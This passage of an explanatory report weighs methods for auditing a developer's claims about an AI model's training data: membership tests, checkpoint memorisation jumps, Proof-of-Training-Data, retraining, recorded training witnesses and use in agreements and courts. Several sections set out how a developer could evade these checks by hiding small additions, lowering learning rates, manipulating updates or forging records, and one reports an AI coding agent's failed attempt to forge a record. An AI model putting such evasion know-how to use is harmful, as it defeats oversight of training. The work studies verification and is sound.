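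A developer could use such a mixture to hide a narrow dataset, but might also create the mixture without meaning to hide anything. So if the regulator found no clear subject in Tarn's chatbot, that would be only weak evidence that the declared list was complete.

Finding a subject would give the regulator a reason to look further. Suppose the method produced words from medical exams. Tarn might have trained on an exam board's past questions, on a licensed revision guide, or on questions its own staff had written, and the declared files might already explain the result. If they did not, the regulator could ask the board for its past questions and for comparable unused ones, then use both sets to test whether Tarn had trained the model on the past questions. This would have a reasonable chance of success if Tarn had fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples with several passes. If Tarn had mixed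 the questions into two million varied examples, the regulator might never find the subject, and so would have no reason to ask the board.

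## What saved checkpoints add

The final weights hold only weak evidence of when a document appeared in training, which is why an order test on final weights alone needs such large samples. *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) sampled text from every stage of a GPT-2 XL training run and found that the finished model had about the same perplexity on early and late text.

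Checkpoints hold clearer evidence than the final weights, because a model's loss on a document is usually lowest soon after it trains on that document. *Hubble* (2025) describes models whose training data contained some passages 256 times. Memorisation of these passages rose while copies were appearing, peaked after the last one, and then declined. In the OLMo 2 experiment, documents inserted early kept only 21% of their largest measured effect by the end of the stage. An auditor with a checkpoint from soon after those insertions would have had a signal almost five times as strong.

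The spacing of the checkpoints therefore matters. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) defines a "loss retention gap", which compares a document's loss when training first reaches it with its loss after a given number of further tokens. If Tarn saves checkpoints so far apart that most of this gap has closed, they will add little evidence beyond the final weights.

Checkpoints don't make ordinary tests on single documents reliable. When Wang and colleagues ran existing tests on their checkpoint-based benchmark, none gave statistically significant results. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* reports that its tests consistently improved when part of the comparison came from an early checkpoint, and recommends this for internal audits. Comparing consecutive checkpoints and pooling many documents gives a larger improvement.

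### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed this approach and named the task Proof-of-Training-Data. They define it as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. The developer hands over a transcript containing the ordered training data, the code and settings needed to repeat the run, and a series of checkpoints ending in the final weights. A valid procedure must meet two conditions:

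- It accepts a true transcript with high probability.
- It rejects, with high probability, any transcript that names a different dataset, however much feasible computation the developer spent on making it.

The second condition is stricter than the one in an earlier idea, *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which was meant to settle who had trained a model. A thief gains little from forging a transcript if that takes as much compute as real training, so Proof-of-Learning only has to defeat forgeries that take less. A developer hiding its data might be willing to use more compute than training takes.

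The verifier could repeat the whole run, but that would take as much computation as the original, and small hardware differences would produce slightly different weights even if the transcript were true. Choi and colleagues looked for checks that need less computation. They accept that any such check will almost certainly miss a false transcript that differs from the truth in only a few documents, and present their methods as heuristics without a proof of security.

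### The jump in memorisation

The main test compares each document with a validation set, which is text that the developer held back from training:

memorisation = mean validation loss − loss on the document

jump = memorisation at this checkpoint − memorisation at the previous one

Suppose Tarn's record places a medical article between two checkpoints, and the model's loss on the article fell by 0.07 from the first to the second. If 0.01 of that was general improvement, the jump is 0.06.

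| | Previous checkpoint | This checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Mean validation loss | 2.41 | 2.40 |
| Loss on the article | 2.45 | 2.38 |
| Memorisation | −0.04 | 0.02 |

Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, slightly less than one pass over the collection. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, which divided the run into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens. On average, memorisation of each segment's text was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, then declined gradually. The pattern also appeared in a run with two passes in different random orders, but it disappeared when they compared the checkpoints with an order the run had not used.

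The same effect appeared in Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, using the data order that EleutherAI had published. It was clearer in the larger models and weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate was low. In the last 18 checkpoints, the effect was hard to detect from a small sample of the data in the smallest model, but it was still clear in the largest.

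A sample is usually enough because the effect appears in most individual pieces of text, not just in the average. To check the recorded order, the verifier counts how many pieces from a segment have a jump above the median for the whole training set. If the recorded order were false, about half would. With 100 pieces, the chance of 65 or more being above the median would then be about 0.2%. The verifier can also combine the counts from all the segments.

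### Declared data that the developer skipped

Tarn might claim to have trained on the medical journals but leave some of them out. Choi and colleagues use the jumps to calculate an upper bound on the share of a segment that a developer skipped:

1. Find the level that separates the lowest 10% of jumps in the validation set from the rest.
2. Count the share of the segment's declared documents whose jumps are below that level.
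3. Divide this share by 10%.

A skipped document should behave like a validation document, with a 10% chance of falling below the level. Suppose 1% of the documents Tarn did train on fall below it. If Tarn skipped nothing, the upper bound on the skipped share is 1% / 10%, or 10%. If Tarn skipped half, the share of documents below the level is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1%, or 5.5%, and the bound rises to 55%. Apart from sampling error, the bound can't be lower than the true skipped share, because the documents Tarn used can only add to the count below the level.

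In the GPT-2 experiment, Choi and colleagues skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data and scored a 1% sample. Over 20 random seeds, the bound consistently distinguished honest segments from those with missing data, even when only 5% was missing. It also worked on the two larger Pythia models but was too loose on the one with 70 million weights. For an honest run of the largest Pythia model, the bound was still only about 5% when the checkpoints were 5,000 updates apart.

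The bound is only the most that could be missing, so a high bound doesn't prove that Tarn skipped anything. The auditor can use high bounds to choose which segments to examine further. To test the claim about the journals, the auditor would probably need journal articles in the validation set, because a model may learn medical prose at a different rate from web pages.

### A seed made from the data

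Like the order test on final weights, these tests work only if the developer fixed the order of the data before training. Choi and colleagues ensure this by deriving the run's random seed from the dataset:

seed = H( H(document 1) ‖ H(document 2) ‖ … ‖ H(last document) ‖ r )

Here H is a hash function, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Publicly known random-number generators turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the documents. The last documents in that order become the validation set. An auditor can repeat these steps using only the documents' hashes.

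Changing one bit of one document gives an unrelated seed. If Tarn trained on Harrow's novels and then deleted them from the declared dataset, the shorter dataset would give a different order, and the jumps would no longer match it. Tarn also can't design documents to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it must fix the documents before it knows what the weights will be when training reaches them.

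The seed also makes the comparison fair, because members and validation documents differ only by a random draw from the same dataset. The auditor therefore doesn't have to search for matched text, a step that caused many errors in dataset inference.

As with the order test, however, the declared documents would still match if Tarn secretly added the novels during training.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses a similar starting point for fine-tuning. The developer commits to the data, and a shared seed determines the batches. The developer then supplies a zero-knowledge proof for each update, which shows that the calculation is correct without revealing the inputs. That would rule out secret additions too, but the proofs cover only updates to a small set of added weights.

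### Undeclared data and retraining

The memorisation test needs text to score, so it can detect declared data that Tarn didn't use, but not undeclared data that Tarn used. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this by adding text to one segment of the GPT-2 run, either more web text equal to 50% of the declared data or computer code equal to 5%. The memorisation test on a 1% sample showed no difference in either case.

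The additions did affect the weights. The distance between the checkpoints on either side of the segment was noticeably larger than for neighbouring segments, which gave the verifier a reason to retrain that segment. In retraining, the verifier starts from the earlier checkpoint, trains on the declared data, and calculates

error = distance between retrained and recorded weights / average distance that the two runs moved

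If both runs moved a distance of 10 from the earlier checkpoint and ended 1 apart, the error is 0.1. The verifier rejects the segment if the error exceeds a tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains that the tolerance must be larger than the error from ordinary hardware noise but far smaller than the distance between independent training runs.

Retraining detected both kinds of addition. It also detected an addition of about 3% to one segment of the smallest Pythia model. The three checks miss different things and require different resources.

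| Check | Can detect | Misses | Cost as a share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation jumps, 1% sample | Skipped data; invented checkpoints | Undeclared data | 1.3% for the whole run |
| Distance between checkpoints | Large additions to a few segments | Additions to every segment, or additions offset by skipping declared data | Very little |
| Retraining a segment | Larger additions and omissions in that segment | Small additions; anything in other segments | About 5.6% for each of 18 segments |

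The 1.3% figure comes from four sets of losses, each on a 1% sample. The verifier calculates losses on the segment's text at two checkpoints, and on other training text and validation text at one checkpoint each. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much work as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% / 3. This excludes any retraining.

A developer could hide a large addition from the distance check by skipping an equal amount of declared data, but the memorisation test should then reveal the omission. If the developer added text to every segment, no single segment's distance would stand out, but retraining a few random segments would probably reveal the additions.

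### Choosing segments at random

The auditor can calculate how many segments to retrain. If a share s of the segments is false and retraining always detects a false one, then

chance of catching at least one in k random segments = 1 − (1 − s)^k

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, derive this for wholly invented segments and report that it roughly matches their measurements. If 10% of Tarn's segments are false, retraining 22 of them gives a 90% chance of catching one. If only one in 144 is false, the chance falls to about 15%.

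The formula holds only if Tarn can't predict which segments the auditor will choose. In SciCheck, the developer must publish a hash of its checkpoints before a random number determines the segments. The checkpoints include the optimiser state (running averages that the training program keeps alongside the weights), which the auditor needs to continue training exactly as before.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to judge runs from gradient statistics, without repeating any training. None of their statistical tests could distinguish honest runs from invented ones that copied genuine statistics. Their models had no more than 500,000 weights. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one retraining, mainly because the verifier trained its own model for comparison.

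*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests having each chip occasionally save a snapshot of its share of the weights, or a hash of it, to make checkpoints harder to invent. It also proposes rerunning parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. This would address a practical objection to Choi and colleagues' protocol, which is that the developer must reveal its data, code and weights to the verifier.

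### Small additions and other gaps

Choi and colleagues state that their method can't yet detect copyright violations, because it misses small additions. Twenty of Harrow's novels might contain 2.6 million tokens, about 0.5% of one segment in the GPT-2 experiment, where the smallest addition was 5%. If Tarn trained on a trillion tokens and saved 144 checkpoints, the novels would make up less than 0.04% of a segment.

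The memorisation effect weakens late in training, when the learning rate is low. A developer could also lower the rate temporarily without reporting it, which would shrink the change in the weights and might hide added data. Choi and colleagues leave open whether a developer could do this without harming the model.

The protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning either. The model generates its answers during training, so the developer can't hash them beforehand or use them to derive a seed. An auditor could apply the checks to Tarn's pretraining and perhaps its supervised fine-tuning, but would need another method for a later stage of reinforcement learning.

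A developer can also make small, targeted changes to the updates. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this while fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. They tried to change 100 selected predictions with the strongest manipulation that would still pass a given check. With a memorisation check over ten updates, 86 of the predictions changed, the same number as with no check. The memorisation check was a simplified version of Choi and colleagues' test and did not include retraining.

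Retraining worked better, but less well on longer segments. When Su and colleagues judged the result by the distance between weights, the manipulation never succeeded if they replayed one update at a time, but it succeeded for 13% of the predictions with segments of 100 updates and for all of them with segments of 2,000. Choi and colleagues used segments of 1,000 updates for GPT-2, so a targeted manipulation might have passed their retraining check.

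OVIG compares gradients instead of weights, using a tolerance set from honest runs on different GPUs. The manipulation never succeeded, even with segments of 2,000 updates. Su and colleagues estimate that replaying 5% of such a run would add 14.3% to the computation. Their estimate is for training only 24.9 million of the model's weights, so it may not apply to pretraining.

### Training Witnesses

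Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, replace memorisation evidence with a record of every update. Their system, Witnesses, runs a recording program on the developer's machine during training. For each update, it works as follows:

1. The recorder saves a fingerprint of the current weights, a hash of the optimiser state, and hashes of the batch of text.
2. The developer's program performs the update, and the recorder takes a new fingerprint of the weights and a new hash of the optimiser state.
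3. The recorder derives a random number from these entries and a secret. With a probability of 1%, it then repeats the update from the same starting point with the declared data.
4. It signs the results and links them to the previous entry.

The fingerprint has to be fast enough to calculate after every update, so the recorder multiplies each matrix of weights by a fixed set of random directions at right angles to one another, then hashes the much smaller result. For example, it might reduce a row of 1,000 weights to ten numbers. A developer would have to change at least 11 weights to alter the row without changing any of those ten numbers.

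A verifier can check that each update begins with the weights the previous one produced. It can also calculate the released model's fingerprint and look for it in the record, which tests Tarn's claim of origin. A compressed or fine-tuned model probably wouldn't match.

The batch hashes cover every run of tokens above a chosen length, so Harrow can search for passages from its novels, and the regulator can look for batches that match none of the declared files. Choi and colleagues' tests do not include a search like this for undeclared text. However, the hash search finds only exact copies.

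Liu and Sharma added, removed and replaced text in the training data, then tested whether a system that replayed 1% of updates could detect the changes. It caught nearly all changes that involved at least as much text as earlier studies had used to corrupt a model's behaviour. Choi and colleagues' test did much worse, especially on additions.

Liu and Sharma spread their changes evenly over the run, which makes detection easier. The chance of replaying at least one of n altered updates is 1 − 0.99^n. Suppose Tarn secretly replaces declared text with Harrow's 2.6 million tokens, in batches of half a million. The chance of detection is over 99% if it spreads the novels over 500 updates, but only about 6% if it puts them all in six.

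The system's overhead was modest. On a model with 2.02 billion weights split between two graphics processors, training took at most 19% longer than ordinary training and used at most 11% more memory. These measurements covered 100 million tokens, far fewer than a full pretraining run, and Liu and Sharma did not test the system on the thousands of chips that a frontier developer might use.

### What Witnesses requires people to trust

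The mathematical guarantee is weak against a developer who designs changes to preserve every fingerprint. If the fingerprint keeps one number for every 100 weights in a row, such a developer would have to alter slightly more than 1% of the weights in each row it changed. During a replay, the recorder also compares one randomly chosen weight, so if the developer changed every row, the guaranteed chance of catching one false update would be about 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000.

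Finding a useful change of this kind may be difficult. Liu and Sharma tried to optimise a model with 100 million weights to behave differently on selected text while keeping its fingerprint, but the fingerprint detected every altered model they report.

The recorder is a greater concern, because it runs on a machine that Tarn controls. Liu and Sharma protect it by obfuscation, which scrambles the program to make its secrets hard to extract. They assume that the developer can't copy, imitate or modify the recorder without invalidating the record. Some of its functions run in the same Python program as the developer's code, and Liu and Sharma call their protection for these "best-effort". A cryptographic proof that the recorder ran correctly could replace the obfuscation, but it would be slower.

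An AI coding agent had eight hours to produce a false record that would pass, and it failed. This is some evidence that easy attacks don't work, but there was no full security audit, and a developer with months to prepare and a strong motive could try much harder.

The record also doesn't cover anything before its first entry, so Tarn could again hide undeclared training in the starting weights. The verifier receives these weights but may not be able to detect that training. For a pretraining run, deriving random starting weights from the dataset's hash, as Choi and colleagues propose, would close this gap. For fine-tuning, the auditor would need a trustworthy record of the earlier run.

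Tarn could also repeat a dishonest run until the recorder happened to replay only honest updates. To prevent this, the verifier must register each attempt in advance and count an abandoned run as a failure.

Hardware attestation could protect the recorder better than obfuscation does, but the replay results would then depend on the chip's security. An auditor would still need to obtain some checkpoints and retrain segments on separate hardware to get independent evidence.

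## Which attested claims the weights can support or contradict

Tarn's record supports four claims, and tests on the weights are much more useful for checking some than others. How much a result should change someone's mind also depends on what they already believed and what else could have caused the result.

### What one result does to a belief

The OLMo 2 experiment gives realistic error rates for two tests. With the twin as the reference, the single-document test detected 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the collection test had 80% power at a false-positive rate of 5%.

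Suppose Harrow thinks there is a 5% chance that Tarn used its novels, and the hospital is 90% sure that Tarn used the medical journals. The table gives the likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that Tarn used the text, and the last two columns give the probability that Tarn used it after each result.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Harrow, starting at 5% | Hospital, starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
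| One document, flagged | 3.8 | 17% | 97% |
| One document, not flagged | 0.97 | 4.9% | 90% |
| Collection, positive | 16 | 46% | 99% |
| Collection, negative | 0.21 | 1.1% | 65% |

Harrow starts with odds of 1 to 19 that Tarn used the novels. A positive result on the collection raises them to 16 to 19, or 46%, so Harrow should still think it slightly more likely that Tarn didn't. The hospital starts with odds of 9 to 1, and a negative result lowers them to 1.9 to 1, or 65%. If the test doesn't flag a single document, the odds barely change, because it fails to flag 96.2% of members and 99% of non-members.

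Harrow could get stronger evidence by testing more novels. About 32 matched pairs would give 95% power at a false-positive rate of 1%, by the formula used for the OLMo 2 experiment. A positive result would raise Harrow's probability from 5% to 83%, and a negative one would lower it to 0.3%. Harrow would need about 220 pairs if the only reference were a published checkpoint.

More pairs cannot correct a flawed comparison. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some flaw, such as badly matched novels, would make the result positive whether or not Tarn used Harrow's books. With 13 pairs, the likelihood ratio of a positive result falls from 16 to 5.7, which raises Harrow's belief that Tarn used its books from 5% to only 23%. Even with unlimited pairs, the result would be positive at least 10% of the time if Tarn had not used the books, so the ratio could not exceed 10 and Harrow's belief could not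 rise above 34%. Once Harrow has a few dozen good pairs, ruling out other explanations would help more than adding novels.

The best test and the material it requires depend on the claim. All the tests require the final weights, or at least probabilities computed from them.

| Claim | Most useful test | What else the auditor must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Compare articles Tarn used with similar ones left out at random | Both sets of articles, in the format used for training; ideally a reference model |
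| Exclusion | Compare Harrow's novels with similar ones Tarn could not have used | Both sets of novels; a reference model |
| Completeness | Retrain random segments, which can reveal large additions | Checkpoints, declared data, code and settings |
| Origin | Compare the model's scores with the recorded training order | A large sample of the declared data, its order, and proof that Tarn fixed the order before training; ideally a reference model |

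### Inclusion

The easiest claim about the data to test well is that it included particular articles, because Tarn wants the test to succeed and the auditor can choose the articles at random before training begins. A positive result supports the claim that the model trained on those articles.

However, a positive result doesn't show that Tarn used the whole corpus. If Tarn had trained on only half of the chosen articles, a test with 13 pairs would still be positive about 36% of the time. A positive result is therefore only about 2.2 times as likely if Tarn used all the articles as if it used half. A hospital that cares about full coverage should ask for checkpoints and calculate an upper bound on the share that Tarn skipped.

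A negative result lowers the hospital's belief to 65% only if the test had 80% power on Tarn's model. The auditor can check this by running the same kind of test on another declared collection, preferably one that Tarn used at about the same stage of training. If that test is also negative, the method probably doesn't work on this model, and the hospital can infer little about Tarn from the negative result for the journals.

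If the other test succeeds and the journal test fails, Tarn needs to explain the difference. Its program may have hashed the journal files and then discarded most of the articles as duplicates or low-quality text. The signed record would then be accurate, but Tarn's statement to the hospital would be misleading.

### Exclusion

A positive result counts against Tarn's claim that it didn't use Harrow's novels, but several things other than the original files could have caused it:

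- Quotations: reviews and study guides may have reproduced passages from the novels. The auditor can search the declared files for these passages and repeat the test without them.
- Near-copies: the declared web pages may include a pirated scan with enough small errors to escape an exact search.
- Synthetic text: another model may have trained on the novels and then written summaries or imitations that Tarn used. The hashes of those files identify the text but don't show what the other model had read.
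- An inherited checkpoint: a developer may have started from a model that already contained traces of the novels. The auditor can run the same test on the starting weights and see whether the effect grew during the recorded run.

The last explanation shouldn't apply to Tarn's pretraining run, which began from random weights according to the record, but it could apply to the medical chatbot.

Whether any of these four cases would make Tarn's statement false depends on its wording. All four would contradict "The model learned nothing from Harrow's novels", but "The run did not read Harrow's files" could still be true in each. An auditor should therefore settle the wording before running the test.

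A negative result rarely proves absence. The fall from 5% to 1.1% assumes that Tarn used either the whole catalogue or none of it. If Tarn had used only a tenth of the novels, a test with 13 pairs would detect this about 8% of the time, and a negative result would lower Harrow's suspicion from 5% to 4.8%.

A more informative report would give the smallest amount of use that the test could probably have found. With 200 matched pairs and a reference as good as the twin, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting use of about a quarter of the catalogue. Harrow could then conclude that large-scale use was unlikely, though Tarn might still have used a few of the novels. This assumes that novels leave traces as strong as those of the documents in the OLMo 2 experiment.

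### Completeness

Completeness is the hardest claim to check, although a single well-supported counterexample can refute it. If the auditor found strong evidence that Tarn trained on Harrow's novels, and nothing in the declared files could explain it, that finding would count against both the exclusion and completeness claims.

Negative results are very weak evidence of completeness. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that Tarn hid one large corpus, which is equally likely to be any of 1,000 candidates. The regulator tests 100 of them with 80% power and finds nothing. If Tarn did hide a corpus, there was a 10% chance that it was among the 100, and so an 8% chance that the tests would find it. The regulator's estimate therefore falls only from 20% to about 19%.

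Testing so many candidates also raises the chance of a false alarm. To keep that chance near 5% across the 100 tests, the regulator would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per test.

Memorisation tests on the declared data can't fill this gap, as Liu and Sharma also point out, and retraining random segments would probably miss a few novels.

### Origin

The test of training order can give far stronger evidence than any other test on the final weights. If the auditor accepts only p-values below 10⁻⁸, and the test reaches that level half the time when the record is true, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 50 million.

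In practice, the chance of some other explanation again limits the ratio. If the auditor thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Tarn fitted the recorded order to an unrelated model, the ratio can't exceed 1,000. A ratio of 1,000 would still raise a probability of 50% to 99.9%.

A positive result shows that the weights descend from a run that used the declared documents in roughly the recorded order. But as Su and colleagues note, evidence of data use doesn't by itself establish that a developer followed the declared training process. Tarn might have used different settings, or fine-tuned the model after the recorded run.

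A negative result counts against Tarn's record only if a similar model with a reliable record shows the expected correlation. In that case, the negative result would suggest that Tarn's record is wrong about either the order or the model.

### Claims about the make-up of a dataset

Some declarations describe a dataset without listing its contents. For example, Tarn might state that half of the patients in its medical data are women. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of checking such a statement without seeing the data.

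The first, inference-based attestation, uses the weights. The verifier trains many small models on data with different proportions of women, then trains a classifier to recognise the proportion from a model's first-layer weights. Exact proportions were often too hard to recognise, so Duddu and colleagues usually also accepted neighbouring values, such as 40% and 60% when the requirement was 50%.

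A test of this classifier used census records, X-rays of hands and a network of citations between papers. The false-acceptance rate was set at 5%, so the classifier would wrongly accept 5% of models whose training data didn't meet the requirement. Across the properties and values tested, it correctly accepted between 5% and 100% of the models whose data did meet it.

The classifier was perfect on census data with no women or only women. When the requirement was 50%, it accepted 13% of honest models. Acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 2.6 in that case and rejection has a ratio of 0.92, so a regulator would learn little from either. The X-ray results at 50% were better, with 53% of honest models accepted and a likelihood ratio of about 11 for acceptance.

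The second method is cryptographic. The developer splits every number in the dataset into two random-looking shares and sends one share to each of two independent servers. If the arithmetic is modulo 100, for example, 37 could become 81 and 56, which add up to 137 and leave a remainder of 37 when divided by 100. Neither share alone reveals the original number. The servers calculate the proportion and train the model together, using only their shares.

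This method makes no false acceptances or rejections as long as the servers follow the protocol and don't pool their shares. But even for very small networks, training took 18 to 35 minutes and the servers exchanged 229 to 1,438 gigabytes of data.

Duddu and colleagues therefore proposed a hybrid in which every developer first takes the test that takes less computation. The verifier can fix the false-acceptance rate at 5% and let rejected developers appeal through the cryptographic method. Or it can fix the false-rejection rate at 5% and use the cryptographic method to spot-check developers that passed. If 10 of 100 accepted developers should have failed, checking 30 at random would catch three on average.

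How much computation the hybrid saves depends on how many honest developers fail the faster test. With the census data and a requirement of 50% women, 87% of them would fail and have to appeal. *Laminator*, by Duddu and colleagues, lists problems with the accuracy, efficiency and scale of this earlier work, and uses protected hardware instead.

The 2023 paper's experiments didn't involve language models, but its arrangement might still suit Tarn's auditor. The auditor could use a test on the weights to help decide which of Tarn's claims should get a more compute-intensive check, such as retraining segments. The auditor should also choose some claims for that check at random, since a test with low power will pass many false ones.

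### When the evidence is independent

A test on the weights is most useful when it can work even if the signed record is false. The auditor can multiply the likelihood ratios of the test and the record if the two fail for unrelated reasons, but doing so would overstate the evidence if the same dishonest act could corrupt both.

Suppose that, if Tarn used Harrow's novels, there is a 50% chance it would give the auditor a different, clean model. The collection test would then be negative 57.5% of the time if Tarn used the novels (half of 20% plus half of 95%) and 95% of the time if it didn't. The likelihood ratio of a negative result rises from 0.21 to 0.61, so a negative result lowers Harrow's suspicion from 5% to 3.1%, rather than to 1.1%.

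Substituted weights are less of a concern if Tarn publishes its model, because the auditor can download the same file as everyone else. If Tarn only offers a chatbot service, the auditor needs proof that the tested weights are the ones answering customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using protected hardware to show that the code and weights are the same during evaluation and deployment, but warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. A flaw in the chips could let Tarn forge both the training record and the proof that it supplied the right weights, so the test would be a much less independent check on the record.

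The comparison texts create a similar problem if Tarn supplies them, even honestly. If Tarn's staff accidentally put novels in a folder of licensed news, any comparison set based on the folder names would contain the same error.

The reference model should also come from someone other than Tarn. If Tarn's own reference model had been trained on the novels, subtracting its scores could hide the effect Harrow is looking for. A model from another developer would avoid this risk but usually be a worse match.

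The loss test, zlib and Min-K% all use the same token probabilities, so their results on the same novels aren't independent. An unusual set of novels can skew the results of all three.

A determined developer can also weaken these tests, so a negative result is weaker evidence when the developer has a lot to gain from it.

### The role of these tests in international agreements

Countries that agree to limit AI development would face the same problem as Tarn's auditor, with more powerful opponents. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of such agreements can depend on whether states can verify them. The main proposals give tests on model weights a small supporting role or leave them out.

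In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into checking declared uses of AI chips and showing that there are no large undeclared uses. To check declared training, a verifier would repeat randomly chosen parts of the run. A developer might construct a false run that passes this check, so the paper lists 14 further constraints that could make forgery harder.

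One of the 14 is that a model should have memorised its most recent training data, as in Choi and colleagues' test. Two others are that the data order is verifiably random and that performance improves with scale as expected. Baker and colleagues call the defences from Choi and colleagues' work powerful, but note that researchers have tested them only to a limited extent.

Baker and colleagues also suggest examining the declared data itself. A verifier could check whether token frequencies look normal, or trace a sample of documents to a public dataset or an outside supplier. It could also measure how well an existing model predicts the data, which would show how similar the data is to that model's training text. They conclude that checks on data and code can strengthen other methods but can't achieve any of their verification goals alone.

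*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Five of them include cryptographic proof of training, repeating declared work, or both. The comparison has no category for statistical tests on finished weights. Its categories are broad, so it may omit a test that a proposal mentions, as it does with Baker and colleagues' memorisation check.

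One reason for this limited role is that many proposals aim to control how much computation a country uses, so the main concern is hidden training runs rather than hidden training data. Shavit proposes to show that a country did not carry out a forbidden run partly by proving which other runs it did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how this might work. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier repeats some of the work, and the data centre shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

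This kind of accounting could support a claim that no large run is missing from the record, but it would be useless for Harrow. If Tarn trained on a trillion tokens, adding 2.6 million tokens of novels would increase the computation by 0.00026%, far less than the uncertainty in any realistic measurement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed processor that would combine this accounting with hashes of the training data, but rates the design as still needing research and development.

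*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a more detailed check. The verifier would record a hash and a time for all traffic entering or leaving a data centre, and the developer would later have to show that its declared work matched this traffic. In principle, that could reveal even a small undeclared dataset brought in after recording began, but it would miss any data already inside. The design does not settle whether the declared work complies with an agreement.

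Tests on a model can't help if the verifier doesn't know the model exists. Choi and colleagues hope their protocol will be useful to countries that don't trust each other, but note that it can't reveal a model the developer hasn't disclosed. Any agreement would first need inspections, chip tracking or intelligence to find hidden models.

### Use by courts and regulators

There appears to be no public example of a regulator, court or auditor using one of these tests to check a declared training dataset. In the closest example, researchers' order test contradicted the published description of a Pythia model.

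In at least one major case, the court could compare the texts directly, so it didn't need to look for traces in the model. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on questions and answers based on Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, the court compared 2,830 of the training questions with the summaries and the original decisions. It found strong circumstantial evidence that Ross had copied 2,243 of the summaries, and it also relied on a concession by Ross's expert.

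Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) reports that an appeals court later upheld the ruling. The appeal concerned whether copyright protected the summaries and whether Ross's use was fair. Legal 500's accounts of two well-known language-model cases, against Anthropic and Meta, also concern whether using books was lawful, not how to prove that they were used.

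Proof is harder when the developer keeps its data secret. Morgante (2025) raises this problem in *Hidden Details of AI Training Data Set Creates Dilemma for Copyright Holders*, in connection with a federal judge's decision to dismiss a group of authors' direct infringement claim. Sugar (2026) still lists how to prove or disprove copying by a black-box model among the basic questions that courts have only begun to address, in *A Spoonful Of Sugar*.

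Civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. Judges don't have to turn evidence into probabilities, but the earlier figures show how Harrow might fare. If the court initially put the probability at 5%, a positive result from 13 pairs would raise it to 46%, just short of the standard. A positive result from 32 pairs would raise it to 83%, but only if the court accepted that nothing else could explain the result. Tarn could dispute the false-positive rate, as Zhang and colleagues argue any developer can with an ordinary membership test.

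Harrow might do better to use the result as a reason to ask the court for access to Tarn's training files. The signed record would then help Harrow too, because Tarn could not hand over a cleaned-up dataset without changing the hashes. The court could check that the files it received were the ones listed in the record, and if they were, Harrow could search them directly for its novels. Finding nothing would not settle the matter if Harrow had reason to doubt that the record was complete.
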